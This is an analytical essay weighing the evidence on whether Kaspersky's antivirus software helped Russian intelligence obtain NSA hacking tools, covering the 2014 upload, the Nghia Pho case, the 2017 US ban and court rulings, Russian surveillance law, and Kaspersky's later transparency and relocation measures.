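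One of the files was a 7-Zip archive, a compressed bundle of files. Malware inside it matched the Equation signatures, so the software uploaded the whole archive. An analyst opened it and found known and unknown hacking tools, what looked like their source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. Kaspersky Lab (2017) says staff removed it "within days", kept only the compiled malware and shared the archive with nobody. The company later required its analysts to delete any classified material they collect by accident.

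Up to this point the account is convincing. KSN is designed to upload unknown malware, and it would have uploaded the documents too without anyone searching for secrets. The NSA had expected something like this. The Intercept quotes an NSA document from February 2012 that forbids hackers to install new implants on machines running recent Kaspersky products, because those products now had the cloud service. A former intelligence analyst told the outlet that NSA hackers needed a mission director's permission to proceed against such a machine. So the upload itself is good evidence of ordinary antivirus behaviour and doesn't point to a willing, compelled or penetrated vendor.

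It is much harder to check what happened to the archive afterwards. By 2017 the investigators no longer had it and relied on the analyst's description of its contents. Deleting it was sensible for an honest company, but a company that had already given the FSB a copy might have deleted it too. Kaspersky found no indication that the files had left its network, but that is reassuring only if its records could reveal copying by a careful spy or a dishonest employee. Its investigators included analysts of non-Russian origin who worked outside Russia, but they were investigating their own employer. The company also offered all its data for an independent audit.

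### The pirated copy of Office

Kaspersky's investigation found another way the secrets could have leaked. Late on 4 October 2014, the computer's owner ran an installer for a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. It included a tool for activating Office without paying, which contained a backdoor called Mokes, also known as Smoke Bot. The backdoor gave outsiders remote access to the machine. Kaspersky's products had been able to detect Mokes since 2013, so the company concluded that the owner must have switched the antivirus off. When the antivirus was running again, it found the backdoor and blocked it from contacting its operators.

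Mokes had been on sale in Russian criminal forums since 2011. In late 2014 someone using a Chinese name and an address in Hunan registered the servers that controlled it. Neither fact does much to identify who was using it, because anyone could buy the program and register servers under a false name. The antivirus was off for an unknown period, during which the operators could have copied whatever they wanted.

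If they did, Russian intelligence might have obtained the files without Kaspersky's help, for example by buying them. But nobody has shown that the operators noticed they had reached an NSA worker's computer. The theory also doesn't explain the Israeli observations, which reportedly concerned searches through Kaspersky's software.

Kaspersky reports 121 further alerts for unrelated malware on the same machine over two months, and suggests that the owner's data could have leaked to many parties. The count probably overstates the danger, because it includes password-dumping tools and old exploits for Java, Flash, Mac computers and FreeBSD, a different operating system. Someone who wrote hacking tools for a living might keep such things on purpose. Kaspersky says it cannot tell whether any of them were running while the antivirus was off.

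### Searching for secret words

The most important allegation is that the software searched for words such as "top secret". Antivirus companies normally collect archives full of malware, but not harmless documents with classification markings. Matt Tait, a former GCHQ security specialist, told The Intercept that searching for such markings would be foreign intelligence work, not a hunt for malware.

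Kaspersky says it searched its signature databases and found no signatures based on known classification markings. It did find one from 2015 that included "secret" and "saidumlo", the Georgian word for secret. An analyst had written it to detect TeamSpy, a spying program that searched victims' computers for files with those words in their names. The program's code therefore contained the words. The signature checked for them in a record of what a sample did in a sandbox and also required the name of a folder that TeamSpy used, so an ordinary secret document would not have matched. Kaspersky suggested that a spy watching the analyst type these words might have misunderstood their purpose.

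This is possible, but the timing is tight. Kaspersky gives no month for the signature, and it discovered the Israeli intruders in early spring 2015, so the analyst would have had to write the signature in roughly the first quarter of that year. The NSA would also have had to study the matter without noticing the misunderstanding. And the TeamSpy signature contains no American code names, which the *Times* said the Russians were looking for.

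The searches for code names have a better innocent explanation. Equation Group malware contained the NSA's names for its tools, such as STRAITACID and DRINKPARSLEY. Researchers routinely search for unusual words like these because they rarely occur in clean programs. An honest Kaspersky analyst in late 2014 would probably have been searching customers' computers for NSA code names, and an Israeli officer watching him would have seen those searches. The reported searches therefore fit ordinary antivirus work about as well as they fit espionage, unless the names had never appeared in malware.

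Dave Aitel, a former NSA analyst who founded a security company, called it "ridiculous" to think that Kaspersky had come across the names by chance. He thought an FSB agent or an employee inside the company had been searching for them on instructions. Tait replied that this would be reckless for the company, because competitors regularly take apart each other's signatures and would notice. Kaspersky makes the same argument, and adds that a second group of employees reviews every signature before release.

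Aitel answered, much as Wardle did, that the company could send such signatures to only a few customers. But that is hard to reconcile with the *Times* report, which describes searches of computers around the world. A Russian spy who searched only what Kaspersky had already collected would avoid this problem, though that is not quite what the newspapers described.

Kaspersky's defence also has a weakness. In July 2017, before any of these reports, former employees told Reuters that the company sometimes took uninfected files from customers' computers to help identify suspected hackers. A spokeswoman did not explicitly deny it. Fortune (2017) noted that Kaspersky's October findings did not include how often this happened. If the former employees were right, the company was willing to collect files that posed no threat when it thought they would help an investigation. That would not show that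 it worked for the FSB, but it would make the distinction between hunting malware and gathering intelligence less clear than the company suggests.

American agencies apparently tried to settle the question by experiment. A passage from the *Journal*'s second report, which a reader copied beneath Schneier on Security's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* (2017), says they spent months trying to make the software react as if it had found classified material on a computer they were monitoring. The results persuaded officials that someone was using Kaspersky to detect classified information. After Kaspersky published its Equation report in February 2015, it noticed several new computers in the same range of internet addresses that were full of Equation samples, and took them for decoys. The company says these computers sent it no unusual files other than programs.

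These may have been the same computers, although neither side has said so. If the agencies baited them with a marked document packed in an archive with NSA malware, the upload would only have confirmed what Kaspersky says happened in 2014. But if the software uploaded a plain document with nothing suspicious about it except the words "top secret", Kaspersky's denial would be very hard to maintain.

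### Nghia Pho and Harold Martin

In December 2017 Nghia Pho, a developer in Tailored Access Operations, pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information at home. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*, he took top-secret paper and digital material home from 2010 until March 2015. He lived in Ellicott City, Maryland, near Baltimore.

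His job, his home and the dates all match Kaspersky's description of the computer, so he was probably its owner. But no public court document identifies it as his. Krebs on Security (2017) noted that neither the complaint nor the government's press release explained what happened to the files after he took them home. The link to Kaspersky came from officials who spoke anonymously to the *New York Times*. Volz and Walcott reported that the court papers did not appear to mention the company or Russian intelligence.

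Admiral Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, wrote to the judge that Pho had left a "tremendous volume" of sophisticated collection tools unprotected, partly on devices connected to the internet, and that the agency had to abandon important initiatives as a result (NSA, 2018). Rogers did not say that anyone stole the tools. He explained that once the government loses control of classified material, it must often treat the material as compromised. The NSA might therefore have abandoned the same initiatives without knowing where the files had gone.

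Pho said he had taken the work home to write better performance reviews, hoping for a promotion before he retired. Prosecutors replied that nobody needs five years of classified files for an annual review, and that some of the material was unrelated to his job. Pho told the court he had not sent anything to anyone. emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018), which quotes a press account of the hearing, notes that the court heard little about where the information had ended up. One part of the plea agreement was still under seal. In September 2018 the judge sentenced Pho to five and a half years in prison, though prosecutors had asked for eight.

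The prosecution therefore confirms the undisputed first part of the story, that an NSA developer kept hacking tools on internet-connected devices at home during the months when Kaspersky says it found them. The case provides no information about whether or how Russian intelligence got the tools.

Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, also took secrets home. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, and prosecutors accused him of taking at least 50 terabytes of data. In January 2019 the press reported that Kaspersky had exposed him. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest*, which credits Politico with the first report, Martin had sent Kaspersky's researchers strange Twitter messages that asked to speak to Eugene Kaspersky and added "shelf life, three weeks". Shortly afterwards a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large set of NSA hacking tools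 online. The researchers found the timing alarming, worked out who Martin was and told the NSA.

A court document confirms the timing of the messages, but the account of the tip comes from two anonymous sources, whose claims in this case helped the company's reputation. Martin was sentenced to nine years in prison in July 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. DW reported that the judge acknowledged there was no evidence he had meant to pass the material on.

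Kaspersky's tip about Martin is some evidence that the company wasn't willingly working for Russian intelligence. A Russian intelligence service would have been very interested in an NSA contractor who wanted to talk, so a company working for it would have had an obvious reason to keep quiet. But the researchers may have suspected an American trap. The FBI had been interviewing Kaspersky employees since 2015, and reporting Martin was the safest thing to do whether or not they had anything to hide. The company could also have told both the American and Russian governments. The tip is not evidence either way on whether hackers or informants were reading Kaspersky's files without the researchers' knowledge, since the researchers would have reported Martin in both cases.

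### How the tools could have reached Russia

Despite their public dispute, Kaspersky and the American officials both say that NSA tools from a worker's home computer ended up on the company's servers. Kaspersky dates this to the autumn of 2014 and thinks the newspapers' sources confused the dates, which is plausible. Even if everything Kaspersky says is true, Israeli hackers could still have found NSA tools on its network in 2015, as the *Post* reported, because the company kept the compiled malware when it deleted the archive.

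The main disagreement is over whether and how the tools then reached Russian intelligence. One suggestion is that the FSB intercepted them in transit. Kaspersky's data passed through Russian internet providers, which must give the security services access through a surveillance system called SORM. Kaspersky says it encrypts the data and does not decrypt it for the government. Andrei Soldatov, a Russian journalist who studies state surveillance, told the *Post* he was very sceptical that the authorities were unable to read it, because a company that works with encryption needs an FSB licence. Access gained this way would be a case of compulsion, possibly through an order to hand over keys, but Soldatov was describing how the system works, not something he knew the FSB had done to Kaspersky.

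Russia would have avoided the encryption by stealing the files from Kaspersky's servers. Intelligence agencies often steal what somebody else has already collected, a practice the NSA calls fourth-party collection. If Israel could get into Kaspersky's network, so could Russia, which had the added advantage that it could recruit staff in Moscow. In this account, Kaspersky's analysts collected NSA tools in the normal way, a Russian spy read the collection, and the Israelis saw the spy at work. This explanation fits the reported facts with the fewest extra assumptions. It would also mean that Eugene Kaspersky could be telling the truth about his own conduct and be mistaken about the security of his network.

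emptywheel's *On the Kaspersky Hack* (2017) proposes some odder possibilities. The Russians might have been spying on the Israeli intruders and copied the files from them, or the FSB might have collected the files while helping Kaspersky to investigate Duqu 2.0. The second idea has a problem with dates. Kaspersky discovered the intrusion in spring 2015, months after it says it deleted the archive, so the FSB would have found the compiled tools but not the source code or documents.

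The same post discusses a CyberScoop report that, according to unnamed US officials, the FSB summoned CIA officers in Moscow in July 2015 and told them not to interfere with Kaspersky. The officials connected this with the FBI's enquiries into the company. emptywheel thought it more likely that Kaspersky had reported the Duqu 2.0 break-in to the FSB, as a Russian victim of hacking would, and that the FSB blamed the Americans. Either way, the FSB was protecting Kaspersky. Governments also protect important companies they do not control, so the warning is weak evidence that Kaspersky willingly cooperated with Russian intelligence, though it does show that the relationship mattered to the FSB.

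The officials who spoke to CyberScoop also said that Kaspersky's sales staff had boasted to the FBI and other agencies in early 2015 that the product could help capture terrorism suspects in the Middle East. Aitel argued that a company prepared to offer this to Washington would surely have offered it to Moscow. Kaspersky denied the story, saying it had never helped any government with cyberespionage. If the story is true, it is probably the best public evidence about the company's willingness to help governments in this way, because it concerns what employees proposed to do with customers' computers. But salespeople exaggerate, and offering to help the FBI find terrorists is very different from searching for NSA secrets.

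On the public evidence, ordinary antivirus behaviour best explains how Kaspersky got the files. If Russian intelligence then obtained them through the company, it is somewhat more likely to have penetrated Kaspersky than to have had its willing help, mainly because penetration requires fewer people to keep a secret. Compulsion is hard to rank because a secret order to one or two employees could look just like penetration. The claim that the files reached Russia still relies on unnamed officials.

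The unpublished evidence could settle much of this. The Israeli screenshots and any logs with them should show which accounts ran the searches, what words they searched for and where the results went. A search from an ordinary analyst's account for a word found in Equation malware would support Kaspersky's account. If the results went to a server that Russian intelligence controlled, the company was at least penetrated. Messages from managers approving the search would show that it cooperated willingly. The NSA presumably examined Pho's computer, and its findings could reveal whether whoever controlled the Mokes backdoor had copied the files.

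Kaspersky also has useful records, including its signature history, the logs of who opened the archive, and any messages the analyst and Eugene Kaspersky exchanged before deleting the archive. These could confirm the company's story, but an outside auditor would need to check that nobody had altered them. Tait argued in 2017 that the American government should stop leaking and state officially what it knew, because a Russian company working for Russian intelligence was too important to leave to anonymous sources.

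## The 2017 US government ban and the court cases

The US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software three weeks before newspapers first reported on the stolen NSA files. It argued publicly that Russia could use the software against federal computers with or without Kaspersky's consent. It did not accuse the company of taking the files or of any other wrongdoing. The courts held that the risk of Russia using the software was enough for Congress to act.

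### From the purchasing list to an act of Congress

Kaspersky sold very little to the US government. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018), federal agencies' active licences in September 2017 were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of the American subsidiary's annual US sales.

Concern about these few copies grew quickly in 2017, after US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had interfered in the previous year's election. At a Senate hearing in March, Marco Rubio asked a panel of experts whether they would feel comfortable using Kaspersky's products. One would not, while another said the company was "not an arm of the Russian government". In May the heads of six intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, told senators that they would not want the software on their own computers. They did not say in their answers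 what evidence they had.

In July the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for the whole federal government, removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors. This discouraged new purchases but left existing copies in place. On 18 July Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security, offering information and his time. The department replied on 14 August that it would be in touch shortly. The company next heard from it on 13 September, when Acting Secretary Elaine Duke issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01.

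The department can issue such a directive to federal agencies to protect them from any "known or reasonably suspected" security threat, vulnerability or risk. It does not have to show that anyone has misused the product. Directive 17-01 gave agencies 30 days to look for Kaspersky's products, 60 days to submit a plan for removing them, and 90 days to start removing them unless the department told them otherwise. It did not cover national security systems or certain other systems at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Fourteen agencies found the software, and some of them removed it before the deadline.

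In a public notice, the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that the directive might hurt Kaspersky's business and invited the company to respond. Kaspersky sent a long rebuttal on 10 November, and its representatives met officials on 29 November. Duke confirmed the directive on 6 December without changing it.

Congress was already preparing a wider ban. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed keeping the software out of the Defense Department, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen wanted to extend this to every federal agency. A version of her amendment became section 1634 of the defence act for fiscal 2018, which President Trump signed on 12 December. Since 1 October 2018, it has barred the whole federal government from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky developed or provided, even in part. This includes products from the many other companies that build Kaspersky's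 technology into their own. The law also covers the national security systems that the directive left out. It has no expiry date, and Kaspersky cannot escape it by, for example, leaving Russia.

### The software's access

In its decision of December 2017, the Department of Homeland Security gave three public grounds for the directive: the software's broad access to the computer, the ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian agencies, and Russian laws on compelled assistance and interception (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2018).

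The department's cybersecurity centre gave much the same warnings about access as the Department of Commerce did years later. It added that antivirus products may be able to intercept otherwise encrypted communications.

Kaspersky answered that its products posed no more risk than those of similar companies, and commissioned the consultancy Berkeley Research Group to assess the dangers of antivirus software in general. The department's specialists wrote a reply and stood by their own assessment.

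Every antivirus product has such access, and the Internet Governance Project warned that other countries could use the same standard to ban American software. But the department relied on a combination of facts, and the district court noted that, on the record before it, no other security vendor shared them all.

### Ties to Russian agencies

Kaspersky Lab (2017) replied on the day of the directive that it had no "inappropriate ties" with any government. The word "inappropriate" matters because the company openly had other ties. In a separate statement, it named the FSB among the law-enforcement agencies it works with, alongside Interpol, Europol and the City of London Police. So the dispute was about what kind of relationship the company had with the FSB and how close it was.

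The department cited Eugene Kaspersky's education and military service, reports that he was close to Russian intelligence officers, and similar careers among the company's other leaders. Much of this came from the press. Kaspersky Lab complained in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) that the department's sources included the Rachel Maddow Show, Fox News and Forbes. It also pointed out that Jeanette Manfra, who wrote the department's analysis, had told a House committee she could not "make a judgement based off of press reporting".

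Two Bloomberg reports contained some of the most specific allegations. The first, in 2015, said that since 2012 people with closer ties to Russia's military or intelligence services had replaced many of Kaspersky's senior managers. It said some of them were helping the FSB with criminal investigations, using data from customers' computers. Bloomberg relied largely on unnamed current and former employees. Eugene Kaspersky called the article sensationalist and accused Bloomberg of exploiting paranoia to attract readers.

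The public allegation does not make clear whether the FSB received foreign customers' private files or just a list of infected computers. Sharing private files would be very serious. A list is much less sensitive and could be part of ordinary police work, since an investigator tracing a banking virus would want to know which computers it had infected.

The second report, in July 2017, had better evidence. Bloomberg had obtained internal emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky described a secret project, requested by the FSB, to protect against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. According to Bloomberg, the company also helped the FSB locate attackers and sent staff along on raids. The company confirmed that the emails were genuine but said Bloomberg had misinterpreted them. It said it had never received a request from the Russian government for any secret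 project, "including one for anti-DDoS protection".

That denial is hard to reconcile with the emails. They are among the best public evidence that the company worked more closely with the FSB than it admitted, because the company accepts that they are real. But the emails concern defending websites and catching criminals, and Western security companies do similar work for their own governments. Nothing in the reported emails suggests that Kaspersky searched customers' computers for secrets.

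The department also cited Kaspersky's licences and certificates from the FSB as signs of a close relationship. They are weak evidence of one, since companies that work with encryption in Russia need the FSB's permission. Manfra made the stronger point that the FSB could refuse to approve a licence unless Kaspersky cooperated, which would give the company a commercial reason to help even without a formal order.

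### The arrest of Ruslan Stoyanov

Ruslan Stoyanov investigated cybercrime for Russia's interior ministry until 2006. He later ran Indrik, a small investigations company that Kaspersky bought in 2012, and became head of Kaspersky's computer-crime investigations. In December 2016 the FSB arrested him for treason. It also arrested two officers from its own information-security centre, Sergei Mikhailov and Dmitry Dokuchaev.

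The case went back to Pavel Vrublevsky, the owner of a Russian payments company. The men had helped to convict him of organising an attack on a competitor. Prosecutors said that information about him had reached the FBI in 2011 through intermediaries, including the American security researcher Kimberly Zenz. She denied being an American agent and offered to testify, but the court ignored her. In February 2019 a Moscow military court sentenced Stoyanov to 14 years in prison and Mikhailov to 22.

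Stoyanov's arrest counts against the idea that Kaspersky was simply an arm of the FSB. The agency imprisoned him, one of the company's senior investigators, for allegedly helping the Americans, and he wrote from prison that the Russian state was protecting cybercriminals in return for their cooperation. But the alleged disclosure took place before he joined Kaspersky, so the case is weak evidence of whether the company's management was loyal to the FSB.

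It also shows why helping the FSB with criminal cases was risky for Kaspersky's customers. In March 2017 the US Department of Justice charged Dokuchaev over the hacking of 500 million Yahoo accounts. If the charge is true, an officer from the FSB unit that investigated cybercriminals was also using criminals to spy. A Kaspersky employee who gave such an officer data for a fraud investigation could not know what else he would do with it.

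Stoyanov's arrest and long prison sentence would also have given anyone in the Moscow office good reason to fear refusing a secret request from the FSB. The case is modest evidence against willing cooperation by the company, but it makes it more plausible that the FSB could compel individual employees.

### What Russian law lets the FSB demand

The department asked Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, for an opinion on Russian law. He completed his report on 2 December 2017, four days before Duke's final decision. Kaspersky Lab's *Complaint In the United States District Court* (2017) objected that the department had introduced new facts and legal arguments at this stage without giving the company a chance to answer them.

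Kaspersky later commissioned a reply from Kaj Hober, a professor at Uppsala University in Sweden who had practised and studied Russian law for decades. *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* goes through the laws article by article. Hober finished it in January 2019, after the American courts had ruled, so the judges never considered his arguments.

The broadest power comes from the 1995 law on the FSB. Hober accepts that under Article 15 private companies, Russian and foreign, have "an obligation to assist" the agency if it asks, in the circumstances and on the conditions that the law describes. Kaspersky's summary of his findings gave customers the wrong impression of this general duty by saying that the FSB might ask the company to cooperate but that it was "not obliged to do so". Hober did conclude that some narrower duties, which apply to communications companies, do not apply to Kaspersky, and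 the company may have had these in mind.

Article 13 of the same law entitles the FSB to receive information from companies free of charge if it needs the information for its work and no federal law forbids the disclosure. Hober notes that the article doesn't expressly oblige anyone to answer. This offers companies little protection, because Article 15 already requires them to assist. The FSB may also place officers inside a private company, but only if the head of the company agrees. An FSB officer working openly at Kaspersky would therefore suggest that management had agreed, at least formally.

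Maggs and Hober disagreed most clearly about a 2006 law on information. The law imposes extra duties on an "organiser of dissemination of information on the Internet", and Maggs thought Kaspersky was one. If he was right, the company had to store metadata (records of who communicated with whom and when) in Russia and provide it to the FSB, and from July 2018 it also had to store and provide the content of communications. Maggs concluded that this and other laws required Kaspersky to install equipment that would let the FSB monitor traffic between its Russian computers and its customers.

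Hober replied that the law defines dissemination as passing information to an undefined group of people or obtaining it for them. Kaspersky sells software to particular customers, does not carry messages between internet users, and is not in the Russian register of internet service providers. This is Kaspersky's best legal argument, because the category seems to fit a social network or messaging service better than an antivirus company. But Hober weakens it by stating that Kaspersky doesn't operate information systems or programs intended for internet users. KSN, which he describes earlier in the report, looks very much like such a system.

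The experts also disagree about how to read a 1995 law on investigations, which allows the FSB to obtain "computer information". Hober points out that the relevant article does not mention a duty for private companies to install FSB equipment, and that companies can appeal to prosecutors and the courts if the agency violates their rights.

The FSB does not need Kaspersky's help to intercept data that passes through Russian internet providers, because it can use the surveillance system SORM. Recorded Future (2025) describes the control panels the security services use to operate it. Maggs noted that Kaspersky did not deny that its communications with customers passed over Russian providers' networks. The duty to install SORM equipment falls on those providers, so Hober's argument that Kaspersky is not itself a communications company does not rule out this interception.

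The Internet Governance Project suggested narrowing this dispute by examining where the data of Kaspersky's US government customers had travelled. Such a study could have shown how much of the data passed through Russia, but it could not have ruled out a secret order to Kaspersky's staff.

The text of the law may matter less than how the Russian state behaves. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that focusing on the legislation "really misses the point", because no Russian company would dare refuse the FSB and no independent court would protect one that did. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, wrote in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *U.S. Policy Toolkit for Kaspersky Labs* that Russian law and practice give the agencies "virtually unfettered authority" over internet companies. Stoyanov's trial gives little reason to rely on the legal safeguards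 Hober describes.

Governments outside Russia can also compel companies to cooperate. A reader's comment on Schneier's post about the 2017 intelligence memo mentions Lavabit, an American email service that closed in 2013 after a court ordered it to hand over its encryption keys. Lavabit could challenge the order in court and close in protest, both of which would be far harder for a Moscow company with thousands of employees.

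### Two lawsuits

Kaspersky sued the Department of Homeland Security on 18 December 2017, six days after Trump signed the defence act. It argued that the directive rested on too little evidence and violated its Fifth Amendment right to due process. It said the government should have told the company about the allegations and let it respond before calling its products a security risk.

The company's argument about timing was reasonably strong. The department had never claimed that the danger was urgent, and it gave agencies 90 days before they had to start removing the software. Two months before the directive, Kaspersky had offered to answer questions. Warning the company in advance might have given Russian spies time to exploit the software, but the 90-day timetable also gave them time.

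Kaspersky said the damage went far beyond its small federal contracts. Its American retail bookings fell by 61% in the last quarter of 2017 compared with a year earlier, and its business bookings fell by 45%. The directive was only one cause. The electronics chain Best Buy had stopped selling Kaspersky's products on 8 September, five days before the directive, and the October press reports must also have frightened customers.

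The first lawsuit did not challenge section 1634, so even if Kaspersky won, the new law would still require federal agencies to remove its software. The company filed a second lawsuit on 12 February 2018, arguing that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that declares a particular person guilty and punishes them without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed both cases on 30 May 2018. She held that section 1634 was not a punishment, and that Kaspersky therefore lacked standing to challenge the directive. A plaintiff must show that winning would probably repair the harm, and cancelling the directive would achieve nothing while the law remained in force. The company argued that cancelling the directive would restore its right to sell to the government until October 2018. She called this right worthless, because no agency would buy software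 that it had to remove a few months later.

The court never decided whether Kaspersky should have had a hearing before the directive, or whether press reports and an opinion on Russian law were enough evidence for it.

### Why the ban did not require proof of wrongdoing

A panel of three appeals court judges upheld both dismissals on 30 November 2018. Tatel (2018) wrote the opinion, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. The government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the main question was whether the law punished the company. Tatel used three tests, which concern the law's practical function, its resemblance to historical punishments and the motives of Congress.

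Tatel considered the functional test the most important. Under it, a law must reasonably serve a purpose other than punishment, given the burden it imposes. Protecting federal computers was plainly such a purpose. Tatel wrote that there was a "not insignificant probability" that Kaspersky's products could have compromised federal systems, and that the harm could have been very great. Congress did not have to wait for the damage to happen. On this reasoning, even a fairly small risk can justify removing a product if the possible harm is large and the government can easily use something else.

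Kaspersky argued that Congress could have chosen a milder measure, such as a temporary ban, a ban that applied only while the company operated in Russia, or debarment, the usual procedure for excluding a contractor from federal business. Tatel replied that debarment would have stopped new contracts but left existing copies of the software on federal computers. He added that a temporary ban would have protected the government less well, and that making the company leave Russia would have replaced one heavy burden with another. Congress did not have to find the mildest workable measure. Kaspersky had to show that the burden was so excessive that the stated purpose was not believable.

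The company also asked why Congress had not passed a general law against security vendors that do business in Russia, keep servers there or give information to Russian intelligence. Tatel held that Congress could reasonably treat Kaspersky as "in a class of its own" because it was the company that experts had warned about. That reason is not entirely convincing, since members of Congress had asked the experts about Kaspersky in particular. But he also relied on a Supreme Court precedent about President Nixon's papers, which allowed Congress to deal with the most urgent case first. Section 1634 dealt with Kaspersky first and ordered a wider review of how the government removes suspect products.

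On the historical test, Kaspersky compared itself to people whom lawmakers had barred from their professions as disloyal. These included priests and lawyers who had sympathised with the Confederacy, barred after the Civil War, and communists in labour unions during the Cold War. Tatel thought the comparison weak because Kaspersky was a large company that could still sell security software to anyone but the federal government. He reasoned that a damaged reputation could cost the company money but could not make it suffer as a person would.

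To show that Congress wanted to punish it, Kaspersky relied on public remarks by Senator Shaheen, who had called the case against the company "overwhelming". Tatel read the remarks as an argument for protecting federal computers. He added that even if Shaheen had wanted to punish the company, a few statements by one senator could not prove that Congress as a whole did.

Tatel said that section 1634 would pass even a strict version of the functional test, which requires a law's non-punitive aims to be "clear and convincing". That phrase referred to the purpose of Congress, not to the strength of the evidence that Kaspersky had spied or had improper ties. Tatel used the records of congressional hearings only to establish what lawmakers had heard, without deciding whether it was true, so his ruling is not evidence for the allegations about Kaspersky.

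Tatel also stressed that section 1634 applied only to the government's own computers, and compared the government to a customer taking its business elsewhere. That comparison would not justify banning sales to other customers, as the United States did in 2024.

The government did not publicly claim to have proof that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. Manfra testified in November 2017 that there was no conclusive evidence that the company had facilitated a breach of federal systems. Duke said she had also seen classified information that supported the directive, but that the unclassified material was enough. The judges ruled without relying on the classified information, so the cases did not reveal whether it contained evidence of spying.

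## Attempts to verify the software, and Europe's differing decisions, 2017 to 2026

Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative on 23 October 2017, less than six weeks after the US directive and two months before it sued the US government. The initiative offered to let outsiders inspect the company's work. These inspections can reduce several risks, but they cannot show what Kaspersky sends to a particular customer on a particular day. European governments had much the same public evidence but disagreed about how much this limitation mattered.

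### Reading and rebuilding the code

Source code is the readable text that programmers write, which a compiler turns into a program that computers can run. Meyer (2017) reported in *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again* that "an internationally recognized authority" would review Kaspersky's source code. In *Trust first* (2017), Kaspersky promised to include updates in the reviews and to open three Transparency Centres around the world. But according to the timetable in Al Bawaba's *Kaspersky Lab Launches Its Global Transparency Initiative*, the source code review would start in early 2018, and reviews of updates and detection rules would come later.

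A careful reviewer of the source code might find a secret account, weak encryption or a bug that hackers could exploit. Review therefore reduces the risk of a crude, permanent backdoor and of break-ins through ordinary bugs. It does little to prevent misuse of the product's normal functions, because a reviewer would expect to find code that opens, deletes and uploads files. A signature that searches for secret documents, like Wardle's, would not be in the source code.

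A company could also show visitors clean code and send its customers something else. Kaspersky's centres, in cities including Zurich, Madrid, Kuala Lumpur and São Paulo, guard against this by letting visitors compile the program themselves and compare the result with the public release. If the two match, the public release contains the code the visitors read. This makes it risky to hide a backdoor in a version that everyone receives. A customer who was sent a different version would have to compare their own copy to find out.

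Updates are a bigger gap, because new signatures can make an inspection out of date the next day. Inspectors would also need to see the signatures that only a few computers receive. A public log of every update would help, provided that customers' software refused any update missing from the log. A signature aimed at one ministry would then appear where others could find it. Someone would still have to work out its purpose, which can be difficult, as the TeamSpy signature shows.

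### The move to Switzerland

On 15 May 2018 Kaspersky said it would move its software "assembly line" to Switzerland. Staff there would compile the products for foreign markets and sign them digitally, so that customers' computers could detect forged releases. The company planned to finish this by the end of the year and to move data processing by the end of 2019, according to Meyer (2018). It finished moving the data in November 2020.

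Assembling the software in Switzerland makes it harder for someone in Moscow to slip extra code into a finished program. But if an authorised developer in Moscow submits malicious code that nobody notices, the Swiss facility will compile and sign it like any other code.

Moving the data probably helps more. FSB officers cannot walk into a data centre in Zurich and demand the disks, and a German customer's files no longer have to cross Russian networks to be stored. The benefit is much smaller if employees in Moscow can open the files remotely, as malware analysts there presumably need to do, because the FSB could then order an employee to retrieve them. Kaspersky wanted an outside organisation to monitor its staff's access to customers' data, but none existed at the time of the announcement. The company said only that it supported creating a non-profit body for the job.

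The move also left out many customers. As of 2022, Swiss servers handled data from Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and several other Asian countries. Data from everywhere else, including Africa and Latin America, still went to Moscow. Kaspersky attributed this to market conditions, customer demand and local regulation. A Brazilian company could inspect the source code in São Paulo, but its telemetry went to Russia.

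An outage in October 2026 raised new questions about the company's dependence on Russia. From early on 11 October, customers around the world had trouble using Kaspersky's account portal, VPN, password manager and parental controls. WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026) noted that the trouble began around the same time as failures at the Russian internet company Yandex, which followed Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian data centres. Kaspersky blamed technical problems and said that antivirus protection and updates were still working and that customers' data was safe.

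The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has officially confirmed one. Even a confirmed connection would not contradict Kaspersky's claims about its move to Switzerland, which covered the processing of threat data but not its account portal or password manager. It would show that customers in other countries depended on Russian data centres for some services, probably without knowing it.

### Auditing the updates

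In 2022 a US official, speaking anonymously to Reuters, said the transparency centres were not "even a fig leaf". The official objected that engineers in Moscow handled the updates and could use them to send malicious commands.

Kaspersky's best reply to this objection is an audit of its update process. Jochen Michels, the company's director of public affairs for Europe, describes the latest such audit in *Kaspersky-Warnung*, a set of emails from January 2026 in the German parliament's lobbying register. The audit followed SOC 2, a standard under which auditors test whether a company's controls worked over a period, in this case from August 2024 to July 2025. The auditors examined how Kaspersky develops and releases its antivirus databases for Windows and Unix systems, including the staff and infrastructure involved. According to Michels, they confirmed that the process was secure against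 tampering.

If the controls work as described, an intruder or a single dishonest employee would find it hard to release a signature unnoticed. The FSB would also gain less by pressuring one person. But the controls offer little protection if managers cooperate, willingly or under orders, because authorised staff could approve a spying signature through the proper procedure. The auditors would notice only if they studied what individual signatures did and who received them.

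TÜV Austria, a certification company, has checked how KSN transfers and stores suspicious files. According to Michels, the check covered data centres in Frankfurt, Zurich, Toronto and Schlieren, near Zurich. Michels does not list Moscow, so the certificate provides little evidence about the safety of data sent there.

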